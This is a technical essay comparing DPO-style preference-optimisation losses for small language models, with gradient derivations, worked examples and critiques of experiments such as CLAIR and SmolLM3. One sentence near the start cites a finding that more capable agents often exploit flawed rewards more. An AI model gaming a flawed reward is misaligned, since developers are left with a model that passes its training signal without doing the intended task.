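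This comparison is the closest any of the evidence comes to isolating the effect of size, because the experimenters deliberately varied size and kept the losses the same. The larger models presumably still started from better answers, so starting quality remains a possible cause of their larger gains. The experimenters lacked the compute to test anything above 6.9B, and their smallest model was twice the size of the 0.5B model that Yao and colleagues used to test their modified losses. Little evidence has been added since. The 2026 list of findings on over-optimisation and reward hacking has no other entry on DPO-style losses, and one of its other entries reports the opposite pattern, in which more capable agents often exploit flawed rewards more.

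## Should the loss depend on whether the model is worse than its training answers?

DPO controls only the difference between the two log-ratios, so the chosen answer can end up more or less probable than before. Which is better depends on how the chosen answer compares with what the model already writes. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, illustrate this with marks out of 10. Suppose the chosen answers score 8, the rejected ones 6, and the model's own answers 9. Training the model to write more like the chosen answers would make it worse. The same training would improve a model whose own answers score 4.

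A strong model can be better than the answers it is trained on. About 80% of the chosen answers in UltraFeedback come from models that rank below Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena. A small model learning from frontier answers is in the opposite position. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues therefore propose Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), a family of losses that set separately whether the probability of each answer should rise or fall, so the loss can be chosen based on how the model compares with its training answers.

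### APO-zero and APO-down

Write r_w and r_l for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. The two main losses are

L_zero = −σ(r_w) + σ(r_l)

L_down = σ(r_w) − σ(r_w − r_l)

The APO-zero loss falls when the chosen answer becomes more probable and when the rejected one becomes less probable. Its anchor is zero, the implicit reward of an answer whose probability has not changed during training. The APO-down loss falls when the chosen answer becomes less probable, provided its margin over the rejected answer does not shrink.

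To find the direction of a training step, we need the slope of the logistic function, δ(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). It is 0.25 at z = 0 and shrinks towards zero on both sides. With g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, as before, a step on one pair follows

−∇L_zero = β [ δ(r_w) g_w − δ(r_l) g_l ]

−∇L_down = β [ (δ(r_w − r_l) − δ(r_w)) g_w − δ(r_w − r_l) g_l ]

The coefficients of g_w and g_l are the pushes on the chosen and rejected answers. The table shows these pushes for each loss in the two outcomes from the ice example, in units of β and with the chosen answer's push first. In outcome A, the chosen answer gained probability (r_w = 1, r_l = −2). In outcome B, both answers lost probability (r_w = −1, r_l = −4).

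| | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss before training | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss, outcome A | 0.05 | −0.61 | −0.22 |
| Loss, outcome B | 0.05 | −0.25 | −0.68 |
| Pushes before training | +0.50, −0.50 | +0.25, −0.25 | 0, −0.25 |
| Pushes, outcome A | +0.05, −0.05 | +0.20, −0.10 | −0.15, −0.05 |
| Pushes, outcome B | +0.05, −0.05 | +0.20, −0.02 | −0.15, −0.05 |

DPO gives both outcomes the same loss, whereas APO-zero gives A the lower loss and APO-down gives it to B. But APO-zero's loss still falls in outcome B, so a falling APO-zero loss doesn't prove the chosen answer has become more probable.

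At the first step, APO-zero's gradient points in the same direction as DPO's but is half as large. Optimisers such as RMSProp, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used, rescale the gradients, so this difference largely disappears. In later steps, DPO still pushes the two answers equally hard, with a strength that depends on the margin between them, while APO-zero pushes each answer with a strength that depends on how far that answer has already moved. In outcome B, the rejected answer has fallen a long way, so APO-zero almost stops pushing it down but continues to push the chosen answer up.

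At first, APO-down does not directly push the chosen answer up or down, because its two terms cancel. Once a margin opens, the term that lowers the chosen answer outweighs the one that raises it, as long as the margin is larger than the change in the chosen answer's reward. If that reward falls by more than the margin, APO-down pushes the chosen answer back up.

Because its pushes fade, APO-zero does the least to raise the chosen answers that have fallen furthest. If displacement has lowered a chosen answer's implicit reward to −4, which at β = 0.1 is a fall of 40 in log-probability, APO-zero pushes it up with a strength of only 0.018. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues nevertheless regard this as useful, and cite earlier theoretical reasons to expect it to make training more robust. The fading does limit how much a few mislabelled pairs can disturb the model.

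### A rule based on the sign of the training gap

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero when the chosen answers are generally better than the model's own, and APO-down when they are worse. By that rule, a 0.5B model learning from a frontier model's answers would use APO-zero. Yao and colleagues later built a variant of APO-zero called APO-hinge-zero.

The rule depends only on whether the chosen answers are better or worse than the model's own, not on the size of the difference. If the chosen answers score 8, a model whose answers score 7 and a model whose answers score 2 would both train with APO-zero. The losses don't measure quality, so a developer has to judge beforehand whether the chosen answers are better than the model's. That judgement applies to the whole data set, although the chosen answer may be better than the model's in some pairs and worse in others. D'Oosterlinck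 and colleagues suggest scoring each pair with a reward model and choosing the loss pair by pair, but they left this for future work.

### The test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested the rule on one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters and had already been through instruction training. They took 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and made four sets of preference pairs:

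- **Off-policy judge:** other models wrote both answers, and the pairs came with UltraFeedback's existing judgements. Most of the chosen answers came from models weaker than Llama.
- **On-policy judge:** Llama wrote both answers and GPT-4 Turbo picked the better one, so the chosen answers were only slightly better than Llama's average.
- **Stronger Preferred:** Llama wrote the rejected answer and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen one from scratch.
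- **CLAIR:** Llama wrote the rejected answer and GPT-4 Turbo revised it into the chosen one, changing as little as possible.

In one example from CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions), Llama counted two Parisian restaurants in a table that listed three, and GPT-4 Turbo corrected the count while keeping most of the surrounding text. The answers in a CLAIR pair can therefore differ clearly in quality but only slightly in wording. They shared 43% of their distinct tokens on average, compared with 24% in Stronger Preferred.

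They trained the model on each set with each of five losses for 18 epochs (passes through the data), using β = 0.1 for all but SFT, which has no β. They tested it on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions where a GPT-3.5 model checks whether each reply matches the known answer. Before training, Llama scored 41.5% on the June 2024 version and 40.5% on the August version. The table gives the change in percentage points, averaged over each run's 18 checkpoints, for June and then August.

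| Preference pairs | DPO | Paired KTO | SFT on chosen answers | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy judge | −0.7 / +2.9 | −2.9 / +1.2 | −1.6 / +0.4 | −2.0 / +1.3 | +0.6 / +3.5 |
| On-policy judge | +0.6 / +2.7 | −0.5 / +1.1 | −0.9 / +2.6 | 0.0 / +2.2 | +1.6 / +3.1 |
| CLAIR | −1.7 / +2.8 | +0.8 / +2.9 | −0.9 / +0.9 | +2.9 / +4.4 | −5.2 / −3.6 |
| Stronger Preferred | −6.9 / −4.4 | −5.2 / +0.5 | +0.5 / +2.7 | −2.7 / −12.0 | −12.5 / +0.2 |

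The CLAIR results are the best evidence for the rule. GPT-4 Turbo's revisions should be better than Llama's answers, and APO-zero beat APO-down by about 8 points on both versions of the benchmark. The off-policy results also fit the rule, since the chosen answers were mostly weaker than Llama's and APO-down came first on both versions. But its lead over DPO was small, and the table shows only one training run per combination. The June version has 988 questions, so a single score near 45% has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

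The evidence for the on-policy pairs is mixed. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues count this set as a success for APO-zero because its best checkpoint gained 4.65 points in June and 5.35 in August, more than any other loss. Averaged across checkpoints, APO-down did better in both months. Picking the best of 18 checkpoints on the benchmark itself favours losses whose results vary widely, so the averages deserve at least as much weight as the best scores.

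The rule fails on Stronger Preferred. A stronger model wrote every chosen answer, so APO-zero should have been the right loss, but it lowered the average score on both versions. Plain SFT on the chosen answers beat all four preference losses. Of the four data sets, this one is closest to the simplest recipe for a small model, which uses a frontier model's answers as chosen and the small model's own as rejected.

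CLAIR and Stronger Preferred use the same prompts, and in both, GPT-4 Turbo writes the chosen answers and Llama writes the rejected ones. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute the difference in results to irrelevant contrasts between the paired answers. A preference loss falls when the model learns any difference between the two answers, and two independently written answers differ in many ways that have nothing to do with quality. Revising Llama's answer avoids most of these differences. But a revised answer also stays close to what Llama would have written, and GPT-4 Turbo may write better answers when it starts afresh. CLAIR could therefore also have narrowed the training gap, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

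In the paper's headline result, APO-zero with CLAIR closed 45% of the evaluation gap to GPT-4 Turbo. This figure is for the best June checkpoint, which gained 7.65 points out of a gap of 17. The average checkpoint closed about 17% of the gap. More than half of the 7.65 points came from TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where the score rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. The score on MMLU questions, many of which also need factual knowledge, fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. Training on revised answers probably changed how the model used or stated what it already knew, since about 30,000 pairs are unlikely to have supplied that many new facts.

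### DPO changes course during training

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also tracked the implicit rewards of 100 held-out pairs from each data set during training. APO-zero ended with the highest rewards for both answers in each pair, and APO-down with the lowest. DPO's rewards were high at first, like APO-zero's, but then fell towards low values, like APO-down's, for the rest of the run. They therefore describe DPO as falling between the two, which would explain why it did not come first on MixEval-Hard for any data set.

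DPO and APO-zero resemble each other early on because their gradients start in the same direction. The later resemblance must come from the way changes to one answer affect others, as in likelihood displacement, because DPO's direct pushes raise the chosen answer's probability throughout training. Anyone comparing the losses after a short training run could easily miss the later resemblance.

Rejected answers also stayed more probable under APO-zero than under DPO. On CLAIR, the models still gave the rejected answers a higher probability than the chosen ones at the end of training, even though the reward margin was positive. The earlier ice example illustrated this with invented numbers. Anchoring to the starting probability prevents some unwanted changes, but it doesn't make a model prefer an answer that was very unlikely at the start.

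### An upward push does not guarantee a rise

All these losses act on a single set of parameters, so a push on one answer also moves the other (the gradient entanglement described above). Take the earlier example, in which the squared gradient lengths were 4 for the chosen answer and 16 for the rejected one, with an inner product of 6. If the loss pushes the chosen answer up with strength p_w and the rejected one down with strength p_l, the chosen answer's log-probability changes in proportion to

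4p_w − 6p_l

The chosen answer's probability rises only if the push on it, p_w, is more than 1.5 times the push on the rejected answer, p_l. In DPO this ratio is always 1, so the chosen answer keeps falling as long as the gradients stay like this. In APO-zero the ratio also starts at 1 and the chosen answer falls at first, but the rejected answer falls faster, so its push fades sooner. If the gradients stayed fixed, the ratio would pass 1.5 when the rejected answer's reward reached about −1.3. By then, at β = 0.1, the chosen answer would have lost about 2 in log-probability, and it would start to recover.

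APO-zero can thus reverse a fall in the chosen answer's probability, unless the fall has gone so far that both pushes have faded. If the gradients overlap more strongly, the required ratio is higher and the recovery comes later or not at all. The same reasoning applies to APO-down. Its first step does not directly push on the chosen answer, but in this example the chosen answer's probability still falls, because lowering the rejected answer's probability lowers it too.

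### Other ways to hold up the chosen answer

The most direct alternative is to add an SFT term, which gives the loss

L = L_DPO − λ log π_θ(y_w|x)

The second part raises the chosen answer's probability with constant strength λ. At the start of training with β = 0.1, DPO pushes each answer with strength 0.05, so in the example above any λ over 0.025 makes the chosen answer's probability rise. As DPO's own push fades, the SFT term has more influence and the model increasingly imitates the chosen answers. That suits a model whose own answers are worse than the chosen ones. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues object that losses of this type cannot lower the chosen answer's probability when the model's own answers are already better.

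*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with DPO and an SFT term on 549 preference pairs, some of which taught the model to call the right software tool. In those pairs, the rejected answer differed from the chosen one only in the tool's name. The SFT term is easy to justify here because lowering the probability of the rejected answer could easily lower that of the chosen one too. The model still lost capability on some tasks.

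DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, acts only when the chosen answer has become less probable than it was under the reference policy. It replaces the log-ratio difference inside the DPO loss with

h(x,y_w) − h(x,y_l) − λ · max(0, −h(x,y_w))

While the chosen answer's log-ratio is positive, the last term is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. When the log-ratio is negative, the push on the chosen answer is 1 + λ times the push on the rejected one. Cerebras includes DPO-Positive in its training software with a default penalty weight of 5. If that weight is λ, the ratio is 6, well above the 1.5 that the example requires. The penalty is zero at the first step, so the chosen answer's probability can fall slightly before the penalty takes effect.

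KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) moves the anchor itself. In its original form it needs no pairs, only single answers with a label for desirable or undesirable. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues write a version for pairs:

L = −σ(r_w − βKL) − σ(βKL − r_l)

KL is the divergence between the policy and the reference policy. The chosen answer should score above βKL and the rejected one below it. Before training, the divergence is zero and the loss equals APO-zero minus 1. As the policy moves away from the reference, the chosen answer has to gain more probability to count as a success, while the rejected answer may also gain a little. When D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared the unpaired form of KTO with an unpaired APO-zero, neither did better on all four data sets, and computing the divergence made KTO up to 60% slower to train.

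Evidence on KTO in small models is limited. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) gives average scores over eight kinds of task, from mathematics to role-play. On SmolLM-3B, KTO and DPO both scored 4.70, slightly below the base model's 4.84. On Llama-3.2-3B, KTO scored 6.31, DPO 6.45 and the base model 6.33. ORPO, whose loss includes a term to raise the chosen answer's probability, matched DPO on SmolLM-3B but dropped to 2.12 on Llama-3.2-3B. Unsuitable settings may well have caused that drop, but it shows that such a term alone doesn't make training safe.

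Noise contrastive alignment (NCA), described in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026), avoids the fading push that weakens APO-zero. Its loss for a pair is

L = −log σ(r_w) − ½ log σ(−r_w) − ½ log σ(−r_l)

NCA starts by pushing the chosen answer's reward up with strength 0.25 and the rejected answer's down with the same strength, as APO-zero does. If the chosen answer's reward falls to −4, NCA pushes it up with strength 0.97, compared with 0.018 for APO-zero. Once that reward passes about 0.69, NCA pushes it back down. Judging by these formulas, NCA looks better suited than APO-zero to a small model whose chosen answers have already lost a lot of probability, though it would also react more strongly to a mislabelled pair.

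### SmolLM3 and other small models

The 8B model in D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' experiment is 16 times the size of Yao and colleagues' model, so applying the rule to small models is an inference. The best-documented small model trained with an APO loss is Hugging Face's SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters and can answer directly or reason at length first. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), the developers took the preference pairs for direct answers from the public Tulu 3 collection. They generated the pairs for the reasoning mode themselves, with Qwen3-32B writing the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones.

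These generated pairs suit APO-zero well. A 3B model probably writes worse answers than Qwen3-32B and better ones than Qwen3-0.6B, so it makes sense to raise the chosen answer's probability and lower the rejected one's. For a 0.5B model, the rejected answers would be about as good as its own, so lowering their probability would help only if the model can learn to write better ones.

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the developers chose the loss. They trained the model for one epoch with several DPO-style losses, on pairs meant to improve instruction following, and tested the results on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of words. APO-zero raised the score by 15 to 20 percentage points over the SFT checkpoint. It also gave the best overall results on benchmarks outside the training domain, which is why the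 developers kept it.

This direct comparison of losses on a 3B model favours APO-zero. However, the gain of 15 to 20 points is over SFT, so it includes whatever plain DPO would have gained from the same pairs. The benchmark also tests the skill that the pairs were designed to teach.

The developers then varied β from 0.01 to 0.99 with APO-zero. A value of 0.1 gave the best results, and lower values made the model worse than the SFT checkpoint. Hugging Face writes that a low β keeps a model close to the reference policy, and concludes that following the preference data matters more than staying close. But a low β is usually understood to let the model move further from the reference, and the APO-zero formula supports this. The loss's gradient shrinks once an implicit reward is a few units from zero, and a reward of 4 means a change of 40 in log-probability at β = 0.1 but 400 at β = 0.01. The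 poor results at low β therefore suggest that the model had drifted too far.

The number of pairs mattered less. Hugging Face tried between 2,000 and 340,000 pairs. Performance was stable over most of that range but dropped in the reasoning mode above 100,000. Hugging Face trained the released model on 169,000 pairs, then averaged the weights of several APO checkpoints and mixed in 10% of an earlier checkpoint to restore performance on long texts, so its scores don't measure the effect of APO-zero alone.

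*EngGPT2* (2026) uses a similar recipe, again with answers generated by Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. The model has 16 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. After training with an APO loss, its score rose from 50.7 to 57.3 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 53 to 70 on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition. These gains are large for a preference stage, but the reported scores only compare the model before and after that stage. They include no DPO run on the same pairs, so the choice of loss may have contributed little.

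The smallest models come from the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), whose models include ones with 350 million, 700 million, 1.2 billion and 2.6 billion parameters. The developers used a family of losses that includes DPO and APO-zero, with each implicit reward divided by the answer's length. One of their examples combines the two, giving DPO a weight of 1 and APO-zero a weight of 0.2 to anchor the probabilities. They also used CLAIR to revise the chosen answers for instruction following. The 2.6B model scored 79.6% on IFEval, against 72.4% for SmolLM3 in the same tests, and the developers credit the CLAIR revisions. But the two models also differ in architecture, pretraining data and fine-tuning, any of which could account for the 7-point difference.

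## How do margin and hinge losses change what a small model learns from each pair?

APO-zero and APO-down specify whether each answer's probability should rise or fall. Margin and hinge losses set how large a pair's reward margin must get before the pair stops affecting training. Under DPO, a pair's gradient shrinks as this margin grows but never reaches zero. Yao and colleagues argue that gradients from pairs a model already ranks well waste computation and slow small models down, so two of their losses set those gradients to zero.

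Most of these losses measure improvement relative to the reference policy, so a pair can count as learned while the small model still assigns a much higher probability to the rejected answer than to the preferred one.

### A hard stop instead of a fading push

DPO-hinge replaces DPO's logistic curve with a straight line that ends at a set margin m:

L = max(0, m − (r_w − r_l))

As before, r_w and r_l are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, and g_w and g_l are the gradients of their log-probabilities. A training step on one pair follows

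−∇L = β(g_w − g_l) if r_w − r_l < m, and 0 otherwise

For each pair, margin and hinge losses keep the direction of DPO's gradient and change only its weight. The table shows these weights for β = 0.1 and m = 1.

| Log-ratio difference, h(x,y_w) − h(x,y_l) | DPO weight | DPO-hinge weight |
|---|---|---|
| −40 | 0.098 | 0.1 |
| −10 | 0.073 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.1 |
| 11 | 0.025 | 0 |
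| 40 | 0.0018 | 0 |

As the table shows, DPO-hinge drops the pairs that have passed the margin but weights all the others equally, so Yao and colleagues' term for its effect, "hard-example mining", is only half accurate. A pair that has nearly reached the margin gets the same weight as one that training has moved 40 in the wrong direction, whereas DPO gives the second pair more than three times the weight of the first.

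In the ice example, the small model starts with a log-probability of −180 for the correct reply and −60 for its own wrong one. DPO-hinge stops training on this pair when the log-ratio difference reaches 10, when the wrong reply's log-probability is still 110 higher. DPO would keep increasing the difference, though more and more weakly. If the training gap is wide, a hinge measured from the reference policy stops training on the pair even earlier than DPO does.

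An older hinge loss, SLiC-HF, has no reference policy. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, write it as

L = max(0, δ − log π_θ(y_w|x) + log π_θ(y_l|x)) − λ log π_θ(y_w|x)

The hinge stays active until the correct reply's log-probability exceeds the wrong one's by δ, so the log-ratio difference on the ice pair would have to reach 120 + δ. The last term is the SFT term described earlier.

In DPO-hinge, β also determines when a pair stops contributing to the gradient, so reusing a value from DPO sets that point too. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for the widely used training library TRL, describes β in its hinge option as the reciprocal of the margin. A pair therefore stops contributing at a log-ratio difference of 100 with β = 0.01, 10 with β = 0.1, and 1 with β = 1.

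### A margin that depends on pair contrast

DPO-hinge demands the same margin from every pair, whether the chosen answer is slightly better or far better. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, let the margin depend on the difference in quality. Their loss, ODPO, subtracts an offset Δ inside the logistic function:

L = −log σ(r_w − r_l − Δ), where Δ = α · f(s_w − s_l)

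The scores s_w and s_l come from people or a classifier, f is an increasing function, and α scales the offset Δ. The weight on a pair becomes βσ(Δ − (r_w − r_l)). This weight falls as r_w − r_l grows but never reaches zero, and it stays large for longer on pairs with a large offset.

In their main experiments, Amini and colleagues set α = 1 and made f the logarithm. The σ factor at the start of training is then d/(1 + d), where d is the score difference. A pair of summaries that people rated 7 and 1 gets a factor of 0.86, and a pair rated 5 and 4 gets 0.50, as in DPO. If d is below 1, the logarithm is negative, so the pair gets less weight than in DPO.

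This matters in the ODPO experiment that trained GPT2-Large (774 million parameters) to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier gave each review a reward between 0 and 2. Under the reward formula, two reviews with the same sentiment have rewards that differ by at most 0.5, so the pair's starting factor is at most 0.33. Rewards for reviews with opposite sentiments differ by 1 to 2, which gives a starting factor of 0.50 to 0.67. Much of ODPO's effect there was to give less weight to pairs with little contrast, which are also the pairs that Razin and colleagues' results suggest we should distrust.

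Taking the logarithm of the score difference also kept models closer to where they started. They reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of about 0.4, compared with about 1 when the offset was the plain score difference. Larger values of α increased both the reward and the divergence.

ODPO's loss therefore accounts for pair contrast, which DPO's loss leaves out, but not for the training gap. In the film-review experiment, and in a similar one on toxicity with GPT-Neo-2.7B, the models wrote both answers themselves, so there was hardly any training gap. If a frontier model writes the chosen answers and the small model writes the rejected ones, the largest offsets will fall on the prompts where the small model did worst. The small model would then have to change most on those prompts, and it may or may not be able to.

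### SimPO measures the answers' actual probabilities

SimPO, the loss that Meng and colleagues propose, drops the reference policy and divides each log-probability by the answer's length in tokens, written |y|:

L = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ )

The constant γ is a target margin. Writing M_S for the difference between the first two terms, a training step follows

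−∇L = βσ(γ − M_S) · ( g_w/|y_w| − g_l/|y_l| )

Suppose the correct reply about ice has 60 tokens with an average log-probability of −3.0 per token, and the wrong one has 40 tokens with an average of −1.5. With β = 2 and γ = 1, which are typical settings for SimPO, M_S is −3 and the σ factor is 0.98. In DPO, the σ factor would start at 0.50 for this pair, as it does for any other.

The two losses then diverge further. In outcome A from the earlier example, the log-probabilities have changed to −170 and −80. DPO's factor has dropped to 0.05, as if the model had nearly learned the pair. SimPO's is still 0.94, because the wrong reply remains more probable per token. SimPO's push weakens only when the correct reply becomes the more probable one per token, and M_S reaches γ when the correct reply's average token is about 1.65 times as probable as the wrong reply's.

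This is the first loss so far in which a wide training gap changes the weight on a pair. Meng and colleagues' measurements suggest that the difference matters in practice. They trained a 7B Mistral model with DPO and found that in almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly, the chosen answer still had the lower average log-probability.

The target margin contributes little on such pairs. With γ = 0, SimPO's starting factor on the ice pair would be 0.95 instead of 0.98. The margin has more effect on pairs that the model already ranks about right. Meng and colleagues found that as γ grew, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its AlpacaEval win rate rose and then fell. The average log-probability of the chosen answers fell as γ grew. Like DPO, SimPO depends only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, so it does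 not protect against likelihood displacement.

Length normalisation improved results more than the margin did in SimPO's ablations. Removing it lowered the length-controlled win rate by 9.6 points on one 7B model and 13.0 on another, while setting γ to zero lowered it by 4.7 and 1.2. Length normalisation helps because it removes the length shortcut described earlier, in which making every token slightly likelier widened DPO's reward margin simply because the chosen answer was longer. Under SimPO, the same change raises both answers' average log-probabilities equally, so the margin stays the same. Even so, SimPO's models sometimes wrote answers up to 26% longer than DPO's on AlpacaEval prompts, so removing this incentive does not guarantee shorter answers.

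Without a reference policy, nothing in the loss ties the model to its starting point. Meng and colleagues rely on low learning rates and varied data to keep it from drifting, and they concede that it could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates. Their models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. A model with a wide training gap would get large gradients from a large share of its pairs for most of the run, so I expect its learning rate would need more careful tuning, but their experiments do not test this.

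### Margin-Sigmoid: when a pair stops teaching

Yao and colleagues wanted to combine DPO's smooth curve with a hinge's safety margin. Write M for the reward margin r_w − r_l. Their Adaptive Margin-Sigmoid loss is

L = (1 − ε) · max(0, ℓ₊ − δ) + ε · max(0, ℓ₋ − δ)

where ℓ₊ = −log σ(M) is the ordinary DPO loss and ℓ₋ = −log σ(−M) is the DPO loss with the two answers swapped. The small weight ε on the swapped loss is a form of label smoothing, which allows for the chance that someone marked the wrong answer as better. Despite the name, nothing in the printed formula adapts: δ is a fixed number.

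The main term gives DPO's gradient until ℓ₊ falls to δ, and then nothing. That happens when M reaches −log(e^δ − 1). With β = 0.1, the stopping points are as follows:

| δ | Log-ratio difference at which the main term stops |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46 |
| 0.1 | 22.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 |
| 0.693 (log 2) | 0 |
| 1 | −5.4 |

Before the first step, every log-ratio is zero, so ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ both equal log 2 (about 0.693) for every pair. If δ is at least that large, both terms and the gradient are zero, so training never starts. Yao and colleagues describe δ only as small, but their model did change, so they presumably used a value below 0.693.

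When δ is below log 2, label smoothing causes a different problem. With δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the two terms together push the log-ratio difference up with a strength of 0.29 (in units of β) just before it reaches 4.3. Just past 4.3, the main term vanishes, but the swapped term still pulls the difference back down with a strength of 0.06. The loss therefore holds the difference at 4.3, whereas the same label smoothing without the cut-off would let it grow to about 22. On the ice pair, a difference of 4.3 leaves the wrong reply ahead by almost 116.

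Yao and colleagues report that this loss did worse than DPO. They argue that a small model needs easy pairs early on to learn basic syntax, facts and style, and that the cut-off forces it to start with ambiguous ones. The formula doesn't support this for the start of training. Difficulty enters the loss only through the log-ratios, which all begin at zero, so at the first step the cut-off removes either every pair or none. They also argue that once a pair has passed the threshold, the loss can no longer refine how strongly the model prefers one answer, which fits the formula better.

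One proposed repair is to start with δ = 0 and raise it over the first epoch or two. With label smoothing, this could undo earlier learning. A pair that had reached a difference of 20 while δ was near zero would lose its main term as δ rose to 0.5, and the swapped term would then pull the difference back towards 4.3.

### APO-hinge-zero: an anchor that may never take hold

APO-hinge-zero applies a separate hinge to each answer. With β applied once, it reads

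L = max(0, m − r_w) + max(0, m + r_l)

The first hinge raises the chosen answer's probability until its reward reaches m, and the second lowers the rejected answer's probability until its reward reaches −m. Yao and colleagues use m = 1 and β = 0.1, so each answer's log-probability has to change by 10 to reach its target.

While both hinges are active, the loss is simply

L = 2m − (r_w − r_l)

In this phase, the loss is a constant minus the reward margin, so its gradient step is β(g_w − g_l), the same as DPO-hinge's. The loss is therefore no more anchored than DPO's, whereas APO-zero's anchor takes effect as soon as the rewards leave zero.

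Under APO-hinge-zero, the anchor takes effect again when one hinge closes. In the earlier gradient example, with the gradients held fixed, equal pushes lower the chosen answer by 2 units for every 10 that the rejected answer loses. Under DPO-hinge, training on the pair ends with the chosen answer down 2.5 and the rejected answer down 12.5. Under APO-hinge-zero, the rejected answer's hinge closes when the rejected answer is down 10 and the chosen answer is down 2. The chosen answer still gets its full push, so it climbs to +10, while the rejected answer's hinge opens and closes to hold that answer near −10.

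This result is better than DPO-hinge's and, in one respect, better than APO-zero's. Yao and colleagues write that the gradient vanishes once the absolute value of the reward is large enough, but in their formula it vanishes only when the reward has moved in the desired direction. A chosen answer that has lost a lot of probability therefore still gets the full gradient, whereas under APO-zero its gradient would have faded almost to nothing.

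The printed formula is ambiguous about how far an answer's log-ratio must move before its hinge loss reaches zero. Yao and colleagues define the reward r with β already inside it, then multiply r by β again in the loss. Taken literally, the formula puts the stopping point at a log-ratio of m/β² = 100 instead of 10. Later in the paper they define r without β, which suggests that the second β is a notation error. They link to their code and evaluation scripts, and the training script would show which version they ran.

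The table applies both readings to outcomes A and B of the ice example. The log-ratios were +10 and −20 in A, and −10 and −40 in B. Pushes are in units of β, and the chosen answer's push is listed first.

| | DPO-hinge | APO-hinge-zero, β once | APO-hinge-zero, β twice | Softplus version, β once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss before training | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.63 |
| Loss, outcome A | 0 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.01 |
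| Loss, outcome B | 0 | 2 | 1.7 | 2.18 |
| Pushes before training | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | +0.1, −0.1 | +0.73, −0.73 |
| Pushes, outcome A | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | +0.1, −0.1 | +0.50, −0.27 |
| Pushes, outcome B | 0, 0 | +1, 0 | +0.1, −0.1 | +0.88, −0.05 |

With β applied once, APO-hinge-zero assigns a clearly lower loss to outcome A than to outcome B, and in B it pushes the chosen answer's log-probability back up. With β applied twice, the loss doesn't distinguish between the two outcomes. In the example with fixed gradients, the chosen answer's log-probability would fall by 20 before the rejected answer's hinge term reached zero and the chosen answer began to recover.

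Yao and colleagues report that at β = 0.1 the log-ratios rarely passed the margin, even late in training, and most samples stayed on the sloping part of the hinge. They attribute this to the limited capacity of a 0.5B model, but a stopping point of 100 or a low learning rate would explain it just as well. Whatever the cause, the anchor seldom took effect in those runs.

While rewards stay close to zero, DPO, DPO-hinge, APO-zero and APO-hinge-zero are more alike than their formulas suggest. They all push the two answers of a pair about equally hard in opposite directions. They differ mainly in overall scale, which optimisers such as Adam largely remove. They still weight pairs somewhat differently, since DPO's weight on a pair falls by almost half as the reward margin grows from 0 to 1. But if few pairs ever reached the hinge margin, a difference in scores between these losses is hard to attribute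 to it.

### The Softplus version

Raising β to 1 or more had the opposite effect. The hinges closed after a few iterations and training stalled. Yao and colleagues therefore replaced the hinge with a smooth curve called Softplus, s(z) = log(1 + e^z):

L = s(m − r_w) + s(m + r_l)

−∇L = β[ σ(m − r_w) g_w − σ(m + r_l) g_l ]

Since s(m − r_w) equals −log σ(r_w − m), this is two logistic losses, one for each answer, with a margin in both. The push on each answer depends on how far that answer has moved, so the anchor works from the second step on and no hinge has to close first. The gradient decays only past the margin, not on both sides of it as Yao and colleagues say. On the other side it rises towards full strength, so a chosen answer whose reward has fallen to −4 gets a push of 0.99.

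In theory, the Softplus version is the most suitable of Yao and colleagues' three losses for a model whose chosen answers have lost probability. It scored below the hard hinge on AlpacaEval, and they conclude that the hard threshold seems essential. But they also say that they had set β too high for the Softplus version, so the comparison can't show that the threshold matters.

### Does dropping easy pairs curb length bias?

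Both hinge losses had slightly higher length-controlled win rates than the losses they modify. Yao and colleagues explain this by hard-example mining. Many easy pairs, they argue, favour the longer answer. Those pairs pass the margin early and stop contributing, so later updates come from pairs in which length alone is not enough, and the model has to improve coherence and accuracy instead. (They place these easy pairs in AlpacaEval, which was their test set, but they presumably mean the training pairs.)

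The first step of this argument is sound: pairs that a length shortcut can solve do tend to reach zero hinge loss first. In the earlier example, the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected answer has 100. If training raises the log-probability of every token by u, then with β = 0.1 the rewards become 30u and 10u. DPO's loss keeps falling as u grows, but DPO-hinge's loss reaches zero at u = 0.05, when each token is about 5% likelier, and raising u further doesn't lower it. The same change would not widen the margin between two answers of equal length, so that pair's loss would stay above zero.

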